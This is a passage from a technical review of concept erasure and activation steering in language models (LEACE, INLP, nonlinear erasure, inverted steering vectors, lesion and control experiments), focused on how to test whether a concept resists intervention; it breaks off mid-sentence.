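If all the classes have the same mean, a linear probe can do no better than a probe that gives every activation the same score. A linear probe's average score over a class equals its score at the class mean. The losses that researchers normally use to train probes are convex, so the average loss over a class is at least the loss at that average score. Conversely, Belrose and colleagues show that if the means differ, some linear probe can achieve a lower loss than a constant guess.

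Many edits make the means equal, so they looked for the one that changes the activations least on average. The result is LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure. For two classes, their formula reduces to

h′ = h − v × [vᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [vᵀΣ⁻¹v]

where v is the difference of means, μ is the overall mean, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. Like plain direction removal, LEACE subtracts a multiple of v, but it chooses the multiple differently.

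Suppose cooking shifts only the mean of the first coordinate, and the overall mean is zero. The coordinates have variances of 2 and 1 and a covariance of 1, so they tend to rise and fall together. Plain removal sets the first coordinate to zero, which turns (3, 2) into (0, 2). LEACE replaces the first coordinate with the value predicted from the second, which turns (3, 2) into (2, 2). Both methods make the class means equal, because the second coordinate's mean does not depend on cooking. The average squared change is 2 for plain removal and 1 for LEACE.

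The difference in how many dimensions INLP and LEACE remove is much larger when there are many classes. Belrose and colleagues ran 20 rounds of INLP to remove 18 part-of-speech categories, such as noun and verb, from BERT's activations. This eliminated 360 of BERT's 768 dimensions, while LEACE eliminated 17. Even after the 20 rounds of INLP, probes could still do better than guessing the most common category.

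Equal means over a whole dataset do not guarantee equal means within every part of it. Ravfogel and colleagues pointed out that gender might be undetectable across all biographies but detectable among nurses. Belrose and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Before erasure, a classifier's success at recognising professions differed between men and women by 0.198 on their measure. LEACE reduced the gap to 0.084, but retraining the classifier on the erased activations raised it to 0.158. A test of resistance should therefore check the concept within relevant groups as well as overall.

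### What nonlinear probes can still find

In the two-coordinate example, removing the difference of means left nothing to detect because both classes had the same spread. Suppose instead that activations for other topics have a standard deviation of 3 in every direction, while those for cooking still have a standard deviation of 1. After removal, both classes are centred on zero along the remaining line, but the other topics lie further out. A nonlinear probe can label a text "cooking" if the remaining value is within 1.57 of zero and "not cooking" otherwise. It is right about 74% of the time:

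½ × P(cooking within 1.57) + ½ × P(other beyond 1.57) ≈ ½ × 0.884 + ½ × 0.600 ≈ 0.742

A linear probe trained in the usual way would learn to give every text the same score. Yet a single cut-off can beat chance here, since labelling everything below 1.57 as cooking is right about 62% of the time. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns convex losses rather than accuracy. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes the similar point that equal means do not force every linear score to chance on AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random member of one class above a random member of the other. Anyone reporting that "linear probes are at chance" therefore needs to specify the measure.

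Nonlinear methods are designed to remove differences of every kind. *Shielded Representations* (2023) kept the repeated rounds of INLP but used neural networks as probes. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* instead trains an encoder network and a decoder network together. The encoder compresses the activation into a code, and the decoder reconstructs the activation from the code and the concept's label. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises any statistical dependence between the code and the label. The decoder receives the label separately, so the code doesn't need to contain the concept.

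If the reconstruction is perfect and the code is independent of the label, no probe of any kind can recover the concept from the code, and the code keeps everything else. The proof assumes that the concept is independent of everything else in the data. Training on a finite sample is not guaranteed to achieve perfect reconstruction or independence.

A statistical test on tweets checked whether any dependence on the concept, the author's race as inferred from dialect, remained after erasure. With BERT's unedited activations, the test detected dependence in all 20 separate samples, even with only 1,000 tweets per sample. After erasure, it detected none at that size. With 5,000 tweets per sample, it detected dependence in 13 of 20 samples on one dataset and 10 of 20 on the other, where chance alone would give about one. A small test set could therefore have made the erasure look complete.

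The results also depended on the kind of probe. On one dataset, where guessing is right 50.1% of the time, a neural network recovered the concept with 52.9% accuracy, while a simple method that compares each tweet with its nearest neighbours reached 57.3%.

An edit can also hide a concept from new probes without destroying it. The same study tried an existing steering method that matches the mean and spread of toxic activations to those of non-toxic ones. New probes detected toxicity with 86.8% accuracy before the edit and 71.3% after it, about the same as predicting toxicity from a text's topic alone (71.4%). When the researchers reversed the edit, accuracy returned to 84.9%. Projection can't be reversed in this way because it discards what it removes.

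Nonlinear erasure is harder to use for testing behaviour. The model cannot continue from the code because its later layers take an activation as input. The decoder can turn the code back into an activation, but the researcher must give it a label, which puts a value of the concept back in. Reconstruction errors also build up as the model generates text. In Qwen2.5-7B, replacing each final activation with a decoded one raised perplexity, a measure of how unexpected the text is, from 3.44 to 2,807. Decoding with the original label damaged the text in the same way, so the cause was poor reconstruction rather than the change of concept. A larger code gave usable text with a perplexity of 10.9.

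Belrose and colleagues conjecture that nobody can reliably hide a concept from every nonlinear probe without damaging the activations, unless they know in detail how the data was generated. In the worst case, the concept could be present in something like encrypted form, which no practical probe could find and no eraser could target. The newer guarantee doesn't refute this conjecture, because it describes what would follow from ideal training and doesn't show that actual training reaches that ideal.

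### Whether the behaviour changes

A model may still use a concept that probes no longer detect, so in 2021 Yanai Elazar and colleagues proposed amnesic probing, which tests whether the model uses a property. The researcher removes the property from the activations, lets the model continue, and measures how much its behaviour changes. If the model relies on the property, removing it should make the model perform worse. Elazar and colleagues used INLP for the removal and, according to Belrose and colleagues, generally found little relation between how well a probe detects a property and how much the model depends on it.

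The reliability of the test depends on how precisely the concept is removed. A probe uses any features that help it predict the concept, including ones that only tend to accompany it, so removing the probe's direction can remove those features too. In 2022 Abhinav Kumar and colleagues showed, in theory and in experiments, that INLP needlessly damages useful parts of the representation. If the model's behaviour changes because of this damage, a researcher would wrongly conclude that the model relied on the concept. In a test of resistance, the same mistake would make a resistant concept look easy to change.

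LEACE partly addresses the problem of collateral damage, because it makes the smallest change that defeats linear probes. Belrose and colleagues repeated amnesic probing on BERT, a model trained to fill in missing words, and found that INLP and LEACE gave different results for where part of speech matters. Removing part of speech with INLP did the most harm at layer 6 of 12, while LEACE had only mild effects up to layer 8 and did the most harm at layer 11. INLP had removed hundreds of dimensions, so its result is hard to attribute to part of speech.

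LEACE's smaller edit also makes it possible to remove a concept at every layer, which Belrose and colleagues call concept scrubbing. Doing this with INLP reduces a model's output to gibberish. They fit LEACE at the first layer, pass the edited activations to the second, fit it again there, and continue to the last. The order matters because each edit changes what later layers receive, so erasers fitted to the unedited model may miss part of the concept.

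One study scrubbed part of speech from seven language models and measured the bits each needed to encode a byte of text, where fewer bits mean better predictions. Scrubbing raised LLaMA-7B's figure from 0.69 to 1.73, while removing random subspaces of the same size left it at 0.69. An older erasure method, which also equalises the mean activations across parts of speech but changes the activations more, raised it to 3.24. Both methods guarantee that no linear classifier can recover part of speech from the activations, so the large difference must come from what else they change.

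Even LEACE may have removed more than grammar. In Pythia-12B, scrubbing raised the loss from 0.62 to 3.20, which is worse than the 2.66 achieved by predicting from word frequencies alone. Belrose and colleagues see their results as strong evidence that the models depend heavily on part of speech. That is plausible, but the size of the effect is a less reliable guide to how heavily they depend on it.

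A careful choice of method avoids the needless damage that Kumar and colleagues identified, but some damage is unavoidable, because no method can remove every trace of a concept and keep all the content correlated with it. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* demonstrates this in a simulation with three hidden quantities, one of which the researchers correlated more and more strongly with the concept. Erasure kept a nonlinear probe near chance and preserved the two unrelated quantities almost perfectly, but it lost more of the third as the correlation grew.

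## Pushing the concept the other way: opposing steering, reversal and replacement

A researcher can push the activation past the point where the concept is absent, or replace the concept's value with one from a different text, instead of trying to erase every trace of the concept. A probe may still detect the concept afterwards, but the model's behaviour may change even where removal had no effect.

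### Four operations on one component

Opposing steering subtracts the same multiple of the direction u from every activation. Reversal flips the sign of the activation's component along u. A researcher can also set the component to a chosen value, or replace it with the component from a contrasting input, such as a similar question without the concept. The table shows the effect of these operations, and of direction removal for comparison, on two activations with components of 1.5 and −1.5. In the last row, each activation's component is replaced with the other's, written g.

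| Operation | New activation h′ | 1.5 becomes | −1.5 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | h − (u · h)u | 0 | 0 |
| Subtracting 4 | h − 4u | −2.5 | −5.5 |
| Reversal | h − 2(u · h)u | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| Setting to −2 | h + (−2 − u · h)u | −2 | −2 |
| Swapping | h + (u · g − u · h)u | −1.5 | 1.5 |

Suppose the model talks about recipes whenever the component is above −1, which is true for the first text but not the second. Removal sets both components to 0, so the model talks about recipes for both texts. Subtracting 4 prevents this for both. Judged by behaviour, the concept withstands removal but not opposing steering.

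The opposite is true when we judge by newly trained probes. Removal makes the two components equal, so a probe can't use them to tell the texts apart. Subtraction leaves them 3 apart, so a new probe separates the texts as easily as before, and only an old probe with a fixed cut-off would fail.

Reversal stops the recipes for the first text and starts them for the second, so half the answers still contain recipes. Anyone testing reversal therefore needs to look separately at the texts where the concept was present.

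Removal and reversal also treat zero as the neutral value, which it may not be. In the first cooking example, the average component was 7.8 for cooking texts and 2.8 for other texts. Removal sets both to 0, which is below the average for other texts. Reversal moves the cooking average to −7.8, a value the model's activations may never have had. Subtracting the full difference of means, which has length 5, moves a typical cooking text to 2.8, as does reversing around the midpoint of 5.3 instead of zero.

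Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, train steering vectors with a one-sided removal that deletes the concept's component only when that component is positive, so 1.5 becomes 0 and −1.5 stays the same. This avoids adding the concept to texts that lacked it.

### Layer, position and strength

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does the Concept of "Dog" Emerge in an Audio LLM?*, tried several of these operations on Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, which accepts sound as well as text. They asked the model whether a recording came from a dog, a cat or something else, and changed the activation of one token at one layer. At layer 24 of 28, removing the dog direction lowered the logit for the word "dog" (the score the model converts into a probability) by 2.8 on average. Yet removal changed only 14 of the 191 answers that had been "dog", while reversal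 changed 53. Reversal moves the activation twice as far as removal along the same line, so the larger push alone may explain why it changed more answers.

The interventions had almost no effect at layers 0 and 8, more from layer 20 onwards, and most at layer 24. But Wang and colleagues derived the direction at each layer from the output word "dog", using a mapping that was much less accurate in early layers, so a poor direction could explain why the interventions did so little there.

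*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) suggests another reason why late layers may work better. It measured how well the directions for 24 families of concepts aligned with the vectors that a model uses to score possible next words. Steering was stronger where the alignment was better. Some concepts were present in earlier layers but not yet aligned with the output, and steering affected them only at late layers, such as layer 22 in a Gemma model.

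Wang and colleagues also compared four token positions, from the middle of the audio to the last token before the answer. At that last position, in layers 22 and 24, the dog direction beat the control directions in six of eight comparisons. At each of the other three, it beat them in at most two. A researcher who intervened only on the audio tokens might have concluded that the direction hardly affects the answer.

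Wang and colleagues set the strength of each push in proportion to the length of the activation they were changing. Adding the dog direction at 6% of that length turned 20 of 180 "other" answers into "dog", compared with 0 and 1 for two control directions of the same size. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) instead gives every token the same push, with a strength equal to a fixed coefficient times the average length of activations without the concept.

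The length of the steering vector also affects how strongly it steers. In *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026), vectors from some datasets steered more strongly than vectors from others, and giving them equal lengths removed much of the difference.

### Reading a dose-response curve

A dose-response curve plots the outcome against the steering strength. Ideally, it covers positive and negative strengths, from pushes too weak to matter up to the damage limit the researcher has set. If the curve is still flat at that limit, the concept resists that direction at that site. If the researcher stopped well short of the limit, a flat curve may only mean that the pushes were too weak.

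When the curve is roughly straight, its slope summarises it well. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) uses this slope to measure steerability. It steers the model at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, records how strongly the model prefers the answer that shows the behaviour, and fits a line.

Over a wider range of steering strengths, the effect may not be linear. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama-3.1-8B towards 50 behaviours at strengths from 1 to 20. Expression of the target behaviour typically rose at low strengths, peaked, and then fell, while coherence and relevance fell throughout. A few behaviours, mostly related to formatting, kept increasing with stronger steering.

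A fitted slope can hide a rise and fall. If a trait scores 30, 50, 60, 50 and 30 at strengths 0 to 4, the fitted line is flat, although the score doubled by strength 2. Comparing only the first and last scores also shows no change. Zeng and colleagues' labels have the same weakness because they depend on the change between strengths 0 and 2.5, so a trait that peaked at strength 1 and then fell back could count as intractable.

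As a counter-intervention gets stronger, the concept weakens and then seems to return. A single test at high strength could therefore miss the range where the intervention worked.

The position of the peak also depends on the vector. For a vegan persona, Bas and Novak found that vectors built from few examples peaked at low strengths, while those built from more examples tolerated stronger steering. The best strength for one vector may therefore be wrong for another vector of the same concept.

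### Directions that work backwards

Even at a suitable strength, the push can have the opposite of the intended effect. Torop and colleagues found directions that detect a concept but suppress it when added, which they call inverted steering vectors. They found them in all 15 combinations of their three models with five concepts: truthfulness, refusal, wealth-seeking, myopia (a preference for immediate rewards) and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction).

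They considered only attention heads whose difference-of-means direction separated the two kinds of text well, with an AUROC above 0.85 (0.8 for truthfulness). They steered each head separately at more than 40 strengths, positive and negative, and discarded strengths that damaged the answers. From each combination they took the three directions with the strongest inverted effect and the three with the strongest ordinary effect, then retested all 90 directions on new questions. One direction for wealth-seeking in Qwen 2.5 14B had an AUROC of 0.97, yet the wealth-seeking score fell steadily as they added more of it.

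Torop and colleagues picked the strongest cases, so their 45 inverted vectors show that the problem exists in every combination but not how common it is. Further experiments suggest that the problem matters in practice. A standard method steers many of the best-detecting heads at once, all with the same sign. When Torop and colleagues flipped the sign for heads that seemed inverted, results improved in 27 of 30 experiments, by 0.9% to 138%.

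They chose which signs to flip without generating any text, by steering a head and measuring the response in later heads that also detect the concept. Adding an ordinary vector usually raised the concept's reading there, while adding an inverted one lowered it. The sign of the average response correctly classified 81% of the 90 vectors. This method is useful for screening hundreds of heads, but trying both signs on a development sample is safer for testing only a few directions.

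A wrong sign can look like resistance, and an equivalence test won't catch the mistake. When a researcher steers several heads together, their effects can cancel. If five heads each lower the share of recipe answers by 4 points and five others each raise it by 4, the total change may be close to zero, although every head had an effect.

A ceiling can also hide the effect of an inverted direction. Suppose 98% of answers already mention recipes, and the researcher subtracts an inverted direction. This strengthens the concept, but the share can rise by only 2 points. With a threshold of 5 points in either direction, the result counts as bounded and the concept looks immovable, even though pushing the opposite way might have suppressed it.

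### Why a correct push may do little

A push with the right sign can also have little effect, depending on the text the model is processing. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, studied this with 50 concepts in four models. They measured a concept by the total probability that the model gives to words associated with it, and showed that for a small push

change in probability ≈ capacity × responsiveness × alignment

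Capacity is how much the push changes the model's word scores. Alignment is how closely those changes match a shift towards the concept's words, and it is negative if they favour other words instead. Responsiveness is √(q(1 − q)), where q is the probability the model already gives to the concept's words. It is 0.5 when q is 50%, but only about 0.1 when q is 1% or 99%. A concept is therefore hard to shift when the model is either very unlikely or almost certain to express it.

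The second case matters more for a test of resistance. Suppose opposing steering lowers the score of every cooking word by 1 and leaves all other scores alone. This divides the odds of a cooking word by about 2.7. A probability of 50% would fall to 27%, but a probability of 99% would fall only to 97%. Lowering the scores by 5 would reduce the 99% to 40%. A concept can therefore seem to resist weak steering simply because it started close to certainty, even though stronger steering would suppress it.

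Shafran and Geva steered at increasing strengths and tracked which tokens gained probability. As long as the text stayed reasonably fluent, about 94.5% of the increase went to the 2.5% of tokens that were already most likely. Random directions showed the same pattern, so this limit seems to come mainly from the context. The limit still leaves many options, since 2.5% of Llama-3.1's vocabulary is about 3,200 tokens. Even so, steering away from cooking mostly raises the probability of words that already fit the sentence. If the likely alternatives are also about food, the model may keep writing about recipes.

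Shafran and Geva then sorted cases from 16,000 web texts by whether each factor was in its top or bottom quarter. When the other two factors were high, low capacity reduced the effect by 84% and low responsiveness reduced it by 95%. Low alignment could reverse the effect, suppressing the concept.

Shafran and Geva took the best direction for a concept in one text and applied it in another. There it reached at most about 40% of the alignment of the second text's own best direction, and less than 10% in early layers. A single fixed vector is therefore a compromise between contexts.

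The effect of steering can also vary within a sentence. In one example, a prompt said that box A is blue and box B is green, then asked for the colour of box A. Shafran and Geva estimated the effect of steering towards green at different tokens. The last token had more than three times the capacity of earlier ones, but its alignment was only 0.14. Alignment was 0.88 at the word "green", seven tokens earlier, and the estimated effect there was 3.2 times larger than at the last token.

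### What predicts reliable steering

Braun steered Llama-2-7B-Chat on 36 multiple-choice datasets, each about one behaviour, such as preferring 10 dollars now to 100 dollars in a week. Steering moved the model's answer in the wrong direction on about a third of all test questions. This share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets.

Braun made each steering vector by averaging the activation differences between paired matching and non-matching answers in the training data. Steering was more reliable for behaviours where these differences pointed in similar directions, and where the two sets of activations were well separated along the steering vector relative to the spread within each set.

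Braun also tried seven ways of writing the training prompts. Some pairs of the resulting vectors were almost at right angles, yet their average effects were similar. Behaviours that were hard to steer with one vector were usually hard to steer with the others. He concludes that one fixed vector is too simple for these behaviours. If so, their resistance to a fixed vector is weak evidence of how they would respond to a push that adapts to each input.

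Bas and Novak found no such relationship. Across their 50 behaviours, the correlation between the separation of the training examples and the success of steering was −0.045, indistinguishable from zero. But the two studies measured different things. Bas and Novak measured separation as the difference between averages, without dividing by the spread. A difference of 4 separates two groups cleanly if each has a standard deviation of 1, but poorly if each has one of 8. They measured success by the average trait score of the steered answers, which partly depends on how strongly the model shows the trait without steering. Braun measured the change that steering caused, which is closer to what a test of resistance needs.

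The effect of steering may also depend on the kind of behaviour. Bas and Novak compared steering with instructing the same model. Steering scored slightly higher for personality traits (90.8 against 87.9 out of 100) and far lower for imitating public figures such as Marie Curie (51.4 against 89.1). They suggest that steering can adjust a disposition but can't supply the knowledge needed to imitate someone. However, their experiment on steering strength gave a different ranking, with higher peaks for personas such as pirates than for personality traits. The study is therefore stronger evidence that behaviours differ in how easily they can be steered than it is for any particular ranking.

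Neither of Braun's predictors can replace a test of the sign, because Torop and colleagues' inverted vectors also separated the two kinds of text very well.

### Whether suppressing is as easy as inducing

The formula is symmetrical for very small pushes, so adding and subtracting a direction have equal and opposite effects. The effects of larger pushes depend on the starting probability. If a concept's words have a probability of 10%, raising their scores by 2 takes them to 45%, a gain of 35 points, while lowering the scores by 2 takes them to 1.5%, a loss of less than 9 points. If they start at 90%, lowering the scores changes the probability more than raising them does.

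Reversing a concept also requires an opposite for it to change into. Sentiment has a natural opposite, and in *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (2026) a vector and its reverse worked about equally well in Gemma-2-2B. The vector towards positive sentiment had a win ratio of 0.64 on positive prompts, and the reversed vector had a ratio of 0.72 on negative prompts. Cooking has no obvious opposite, so it is harder to predict what a model will write when a researcher subtracts the cooking vector.

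Wu and colleagues used the same trained vectors to induce hundreds of concepts and to suppress them. The raw scores for the two tasks aren't comparable, because the prompts differed and suppression scores are higher when the concept is absent. A fairer comparison is with the score from a written instruction on the same task. In the two largest models, Gemma-3-12B and 27B, steering reached 80% to 83% of the instruction's score on both tasks. In Gemma-2-2B, steering at layer 10 reached 108% of the instruction's score for inducing concepts and 86% for suppressing them. When users told the model to ignore the instruction, steering generally suppressed concepts better than the instruction did.

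Other results are far less balanced. Raj's steering lowered the average sycophancy grade by 0.94 but raised it by only 0.48. Wang and colleagues found a much larger asymmetry when they exchanged the dog and cat components within an activation. The exchange shifted the gap between the two words' scores by similar amounts, 4.8 for dog recordings and 4.4 for cat recordings. But at a somewhat higher strength, it turned 93 of 191 "dog" answers into "cat" and only 1 of 190 "cat" answers into "dog". One possible reason is that "cat" started further ahead in the "cat" answers than "dog" did in the "dog" answers. A researcher can check this by measuring both leads before the intervention, which also gives an idea of how much stronger the push would have to be to change the answer.

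## Telling a moved concept from a damaged model

A researcher can misread the result of a counter-intervention in two ways. A model steered towards cooking may stop mentioning recipes because it can no longer write sentences, and a researcher who counts only recipes will mistake this damage for a shift in the concept. The model may also keep mentioning recipes because the researcher's code edited the wrong layer or used a poor estimate of the direction, and the researcher will then mistake a faulty intervention for resistance.

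Researchers test for damage by repeating the intervention with random directions of matched size, checking that the text is still coherent, and measuring the model's performance on unrelated tasks. They detect a faulty intervention with a positive control, applying the same procedure to a case they know can be moved.

### Switching off heads to imitate aphasia

Aphasia is a language disorder caused by brain damage, most often from a stroke. People with Broca's aphasia speak in short, broken phrases, while people with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but convey little. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attempt to produce similarly impaired text in 11 language models by switching off attention heads, and then to reverse the effect.

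The researchers first trained a classifier to sort text into ordinary speech, three classes of aphasic speech, and "model scrambles", meaning output that no person would produce, such as endless loops or stray brackets. The human examples were transcripts of people retelling Cinderella or explaining how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

They then gave each model the same two tasks. They set the output of one head at a time to zero and ranked the heads by how strongly the classifier detected the target kind of aphasia in the model's answer. Next, they switched off heads in that order, keeping the earlier ones off, until the classifier's probability for the target passed 0.5. Finally, they switched back on every head they could without losing the effect. They call the heads that stayed off a lesion.

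This worked in 54 of 66 combinations of model, task and target, and produced scrambled text in the others. With 101 heads turned off, Llama-2-13B-chat's story became "to tell a tale of Ct.. to tell me", but the model still answered that it knew Cinderella.

### Trying to undo the lesions

For each target, the researchers took the model's mean activation on transcripts of people with that kind of aphasia and subtracted its mean activation on transcripts of people without aphasia. If a lesion works by shifting activations along the resulting direction, removing or subtracting that direction should restore ordinary speech even with the heads still switched off, and random directions should do much less.

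The researchers subtracted the direction at one of eight layers and at one of four strengths, from half to four times the average length of an activation. This made 32 pushes per lesion, or 1,728 across the 54 lesions. They repeated each push with three random directions scaled to the same length, which added 5,184 pushes.

A push "undid" a lesion if the target's probability was 0.5 or less and another class was the most probable. Answers shorter than 20 characters didn't count. Scrambled text can meet this definition.

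| Result | Matching direction | Random directions |
|---|---|---|
| All pushes | 1,728 | 5,184 |
| Undid the lesion | 1,643 (95%) | 4,720 (91%) |
| Undid it, but the classifier labelled the answer scrambled | 1,411 (82%) | 4,290 (83%) |
| Undid it with fluent text that the classifier labelled ordinary speech | 167 (9.7%) | 271 (5.2%) |
| Restored the original answer word for word | 0 | 0 |

Only about 4 percentage points of the 95% success rate can be credited to the choice of direction, because random directions did almost as well. Without that control, the 95% would look like strong evidence that the lesions act through the matching direction. The result would fail Eftekharizadeh's rule, that a control must reproduce less than half of an effect, by a wide margin.

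The matching direction does a little better on the count of fluent, ordinary answers. It produced them almost twice as often as random directions did, but still in fewer than one push in ten. Weak pushes worked best. At half the average activation length, the classifier labelled the answers ordinary speech for 22% of matching pushes and 15% of random ones, and at four times that length it labelled none that way.

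Removing the matching direction after every layer undid 53 of the 54 lesions, but the classifier labelled 52 of those 53 answers scrambled and none ordinary. Removing each of the three random directions undid 51, 50 and 50 lesions, and 34 of these 151 answers were fluent, ordinary speech. Removing the matching direction also harmed models with no lesion. It made 20 of their 54 answers fail a fluency check and, in three cases, made the answer look aphasic.

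The search method may partly explain why the lesions were so easy to undo. It kept only heads that the effect depended on, which made each lesion fragile. However, random removals also undid lesions from a different search in 21 of 27 attempts. A broader explanation is that aphasic speech is a narrow category, so almost any disturbance moves an answer out of it.

### A behaviour that random removal leaves alone

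In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, Jalal-Kamali (2026) studied a behaviour that proved much less fragile. When a request has a slightly wrong tone or emphasis, Llama-3.3-70B sometimes asks a clarifying question instead of answering. It did this for 42 of 100 such requests, by the majority label of a panel of language models.

Jalal-Kamali computed a direction at layer 40 of 80 as the difference of means between prompts that led to clarifying questions and prompts that did not. Jalal-Kamali computed it from one half of the prompts and tested it on the other, then swapped the halves. Each test compared removing this direction at every layer with removing a random direction at every layer.

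| Clarifying questions, out of 50 | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 21 | 23 |
| Fitted direction removed | 9 | 5 |
| Random direction removed | 19 | 23 |

Most of the individual answers that changed also changed as intended. In the first test, removing the fitted direction stopped 14 clarifying questions and added 2. In the second, it stopped 18 and added none. The directions from the two halves were similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.82, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

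Random removal changed the wording of 42 answers in the first test and 44 in the second, so it did affect the model, but not whether the model asked a clarifying question. Word-for-word recovery, which no push achieved in the aphasia study, is therefore too strict a standard, because a model can keep the same behaviour while changing its wording. The outcome measure must exclude scrambled text but allow a different sensible answer.

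The number of random directions also matters. If a fitted direction were no better than random, it would still beat a single random direction half the time, and all three of three random directions a quarter of the time. A researcher who relies on rank alone needs 19 random directions to reduce this chance to 5%. Jalal-Kamali used one random direction per test, so the evidence comes from how large the gap was and from its appearing again in the second test.

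Jalal-Kamali also added and subtracted the fitted direction at layer 40. The rate of clarifying questions rose steadily from 0% at the strongest negative push to 86% at the strongest positive one, and the answers stayed fluent and relevant. But the strongest pushes were about as long as a typical activation, and Jalal-Kamali did not repeat them with random directions. In the aphasia study, random pushes half that long, relative to the activations, undid most lesions. The removal tests are therefore better evidence that this particular direction matters.

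### How much signal an intervention takes out

Giving two directions the same length makes the effects of adding them comparable in size, but not the effects of removing them. If u has length 1, adding 4u changes an activation by 4, whatever the direction of u. Removing u subtracts the activation's component along u. For the activation (10, 1), removing the first coordinate therefore takes away 10, while removing the second takes away 1.

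Researchers call the average squared amount along a direction, or a set of directions, its energy. A random direction usually has very little energy. In a model with d numbers per activation, k random directions at right angles to each other contain on average a fraction k/d of the activation's squared length. Llama-3.3-70B has 8,192 numbers per activation, so removing one random direction typically removes a component about 1/90 as long as the activation.

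Activations vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others, so a concept direction may have much more energy than a random one. Removing it might then do more harm because it removes more, whatever the direction encodes. Jalal-Kamali matched the directions' lengths but not the amounts removed, so the random removals may have been much milder. The aphasia researchers acknowledge the same limitation in their removals.

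In *DECODESHARE*, Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether energy alone can explain such damage. They recorded activations while models generated text for a range of tasks, and found a small set of directions along which the activations varied noticeably in many or all of the tasks. In one layer of Llama-2-7B-Chat, the set contained about a hundred of the 4,096 directions. Removing it made the model much worse at several tasks, but the set also had unusually high energy.

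They therefore built two controls from directions outside the shared set. One used the same number of directions but multiplied the amount subtracted by

√(energy of the shared set ÷ energy of the control set)

which makes the average squared change equal. The other simply removed more directions until their combined energy matched. That took 1,843 directions. The table shows accuracy in percent for four of the eight tasks in this experiment, with the shared set removed completely.

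| Task | No removal | Shared set removed | Same number of other directions, scaled up | 1,843 other directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 51.7 | 21.7 | 47.8 | 54.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 47.4 | 27.0 | 41.0 | 46.5 |
| OpenBookQA | 51.2 | 27.2 | 45.4 | 48.0 |
| StrategyQA | 55.5 | 54.9 | 49.2 | 51.5 |

On the first three tasks, removing the shared set did far more harm than either control, so energy alone doesn't explain the damage. On StrategyQA, however, both controls did more harm.

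The size of the intervention still matters. When Shao and colleagues increased the strength by half, the scaled control fell to 24.0% on CommonsenseQA, close to the 21.0% for the shared set. One reason may be that scaling can reverse a component instead of removing it. Subtracting α times a component leaves (1 − α) times the original, so α = 3 leaves it twice as large and with the opposite sign. Removing more directions avoids this but affects a much larger part of the activation. Neither way of matching is perfect, so using both gives a better test.

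A researcher can also choose control directions that are likely to have more energy than purely random ones, such as Eftekharizadeh's directions fitted to scrambled labels. The researcher can then measure how much energy each control removes and report it next to the result.

### Coherent text and unrelated tasks

Suppose 80 of 100 answers mention recipes before an intervention, and the other 20 are sensible answers about dice. Afterwards, 20 mention recipes, 15 are sensible answers about dice, and 65 are gibberish. Recipe answers have fallen by 60, but sensible answers about dice have fallen too. Leaving out the gibberish gives a recipe rate of 57% (20 of 35), down from 80%, but the intervention may only have broken a larger share of the recipe answers than of the dice answers. It is better to report all three counts and require an increase in sensible answers without the concept.

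The aphasia researchers counted an answer as fluent if compressing it left at least a quarter of its length, which rules out endless repetition, and if at least 80% of its characters other than spaces belonged to dictionary words. All 54 answers from the undamaged models passed this test, but the classifier labelled 13 of them scrambled, so its counts of 1,411 and 4,290 scrambled answers are probably somewhat too high.

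The classifier also made the opposite mistake. When the researchers steered undamaged models towards Broca's aphasia, one answer consisted of the word "Question", 171 line breaks, "yes" and "no", and the classifier gave Broca's aphasia a probability of 0.94. On the prompts used to choose the steering settings, the classifier labelled all 14 answers as Broca's aphasia, while human experts called 9 of them scrambled. The researchers had chosen the settings by the classifier's score, which favours the kinds of broken text that it mislabels. Using one measure to choose the steering strength and another to judge the result reduces this risk.

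A fluency test can't detect fluent nonsense, so researchers also need unrelated tasks. Models with lesions got a median of 4 out of 15 short comprehension and repetition questions right, compared with 8.5 for the same models without lesions. On new prompts, the targeted kind of aphasia appeared in only 1 of 184 answers from models with Broca's or Wernicke's lesions. The lesions had thus damaged language in general and produced the targeted aphasia only on the prompt used in the search. Steering carried over better, producing the targeted kind in 67 of 153 answers to new prompts, according to the classifier. Before trying to undo an induced concept, a researcher should check that it appears on more than one prompt.

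On tasks with fixed options, Shao and colleagues separated bad decisions from broken output by comparing the probabilities the model gave to the possible answers. A model that can't format its reply, or never stops writing, can still be scored this way. The losses in the table above were measured with this method, so they aren't just formatting failures.

Shao and colleagues also put the removed part of the activation back. In one layer of Llama-2-7B-Chat, restoring it during a single generation step corrected 385 of 449 answers that removal had made wrong. In a further test on one set of questions, using the same part of the activation from a different question worked about as well. The removed part is therefore probably something the model uses for many questions, rather than something specific to each one.

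A concept direction can overlap with this shared set. In three tests, about 40% of a steering vector's length lay within it, so removing such a vector might disrupt general processing along with the concept. Shao and colleagues subtracted the shared part from the vectors and steered with the rest. The average effect fell by about a fifth on one task, fell slightly on another, and rose by more than half on the third. A researcher can also subtract the shared part from a concept direction before removing that direction from the model. If the behaviour still changes, general disruption is a less likely explanation.

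### A positive control with a known answer

The checks so far help when an intervention seems to work. When nothing changes, a researcher needs to know whether the procedure could have changed anything, and the best way to find out is to try it on a case where the answer is already known.

Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, built networks that make this possible. Each network takes a colour's red, green and blue values, converts them into a code of four or five numbers, and reconstructs the colour from that code. During training, Fraser and Wielopolski pulled a few examples labelled "red", less than 0.1% of the data, towards the first axis of the code. They therefore knew the concept's direction before they intervened and did not have to estimate it.

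They could also predict what removal would do. If the network outputs medium grey when it loses the red component, then (1, 0, 0), pure red, becomes (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), and the average squared error is

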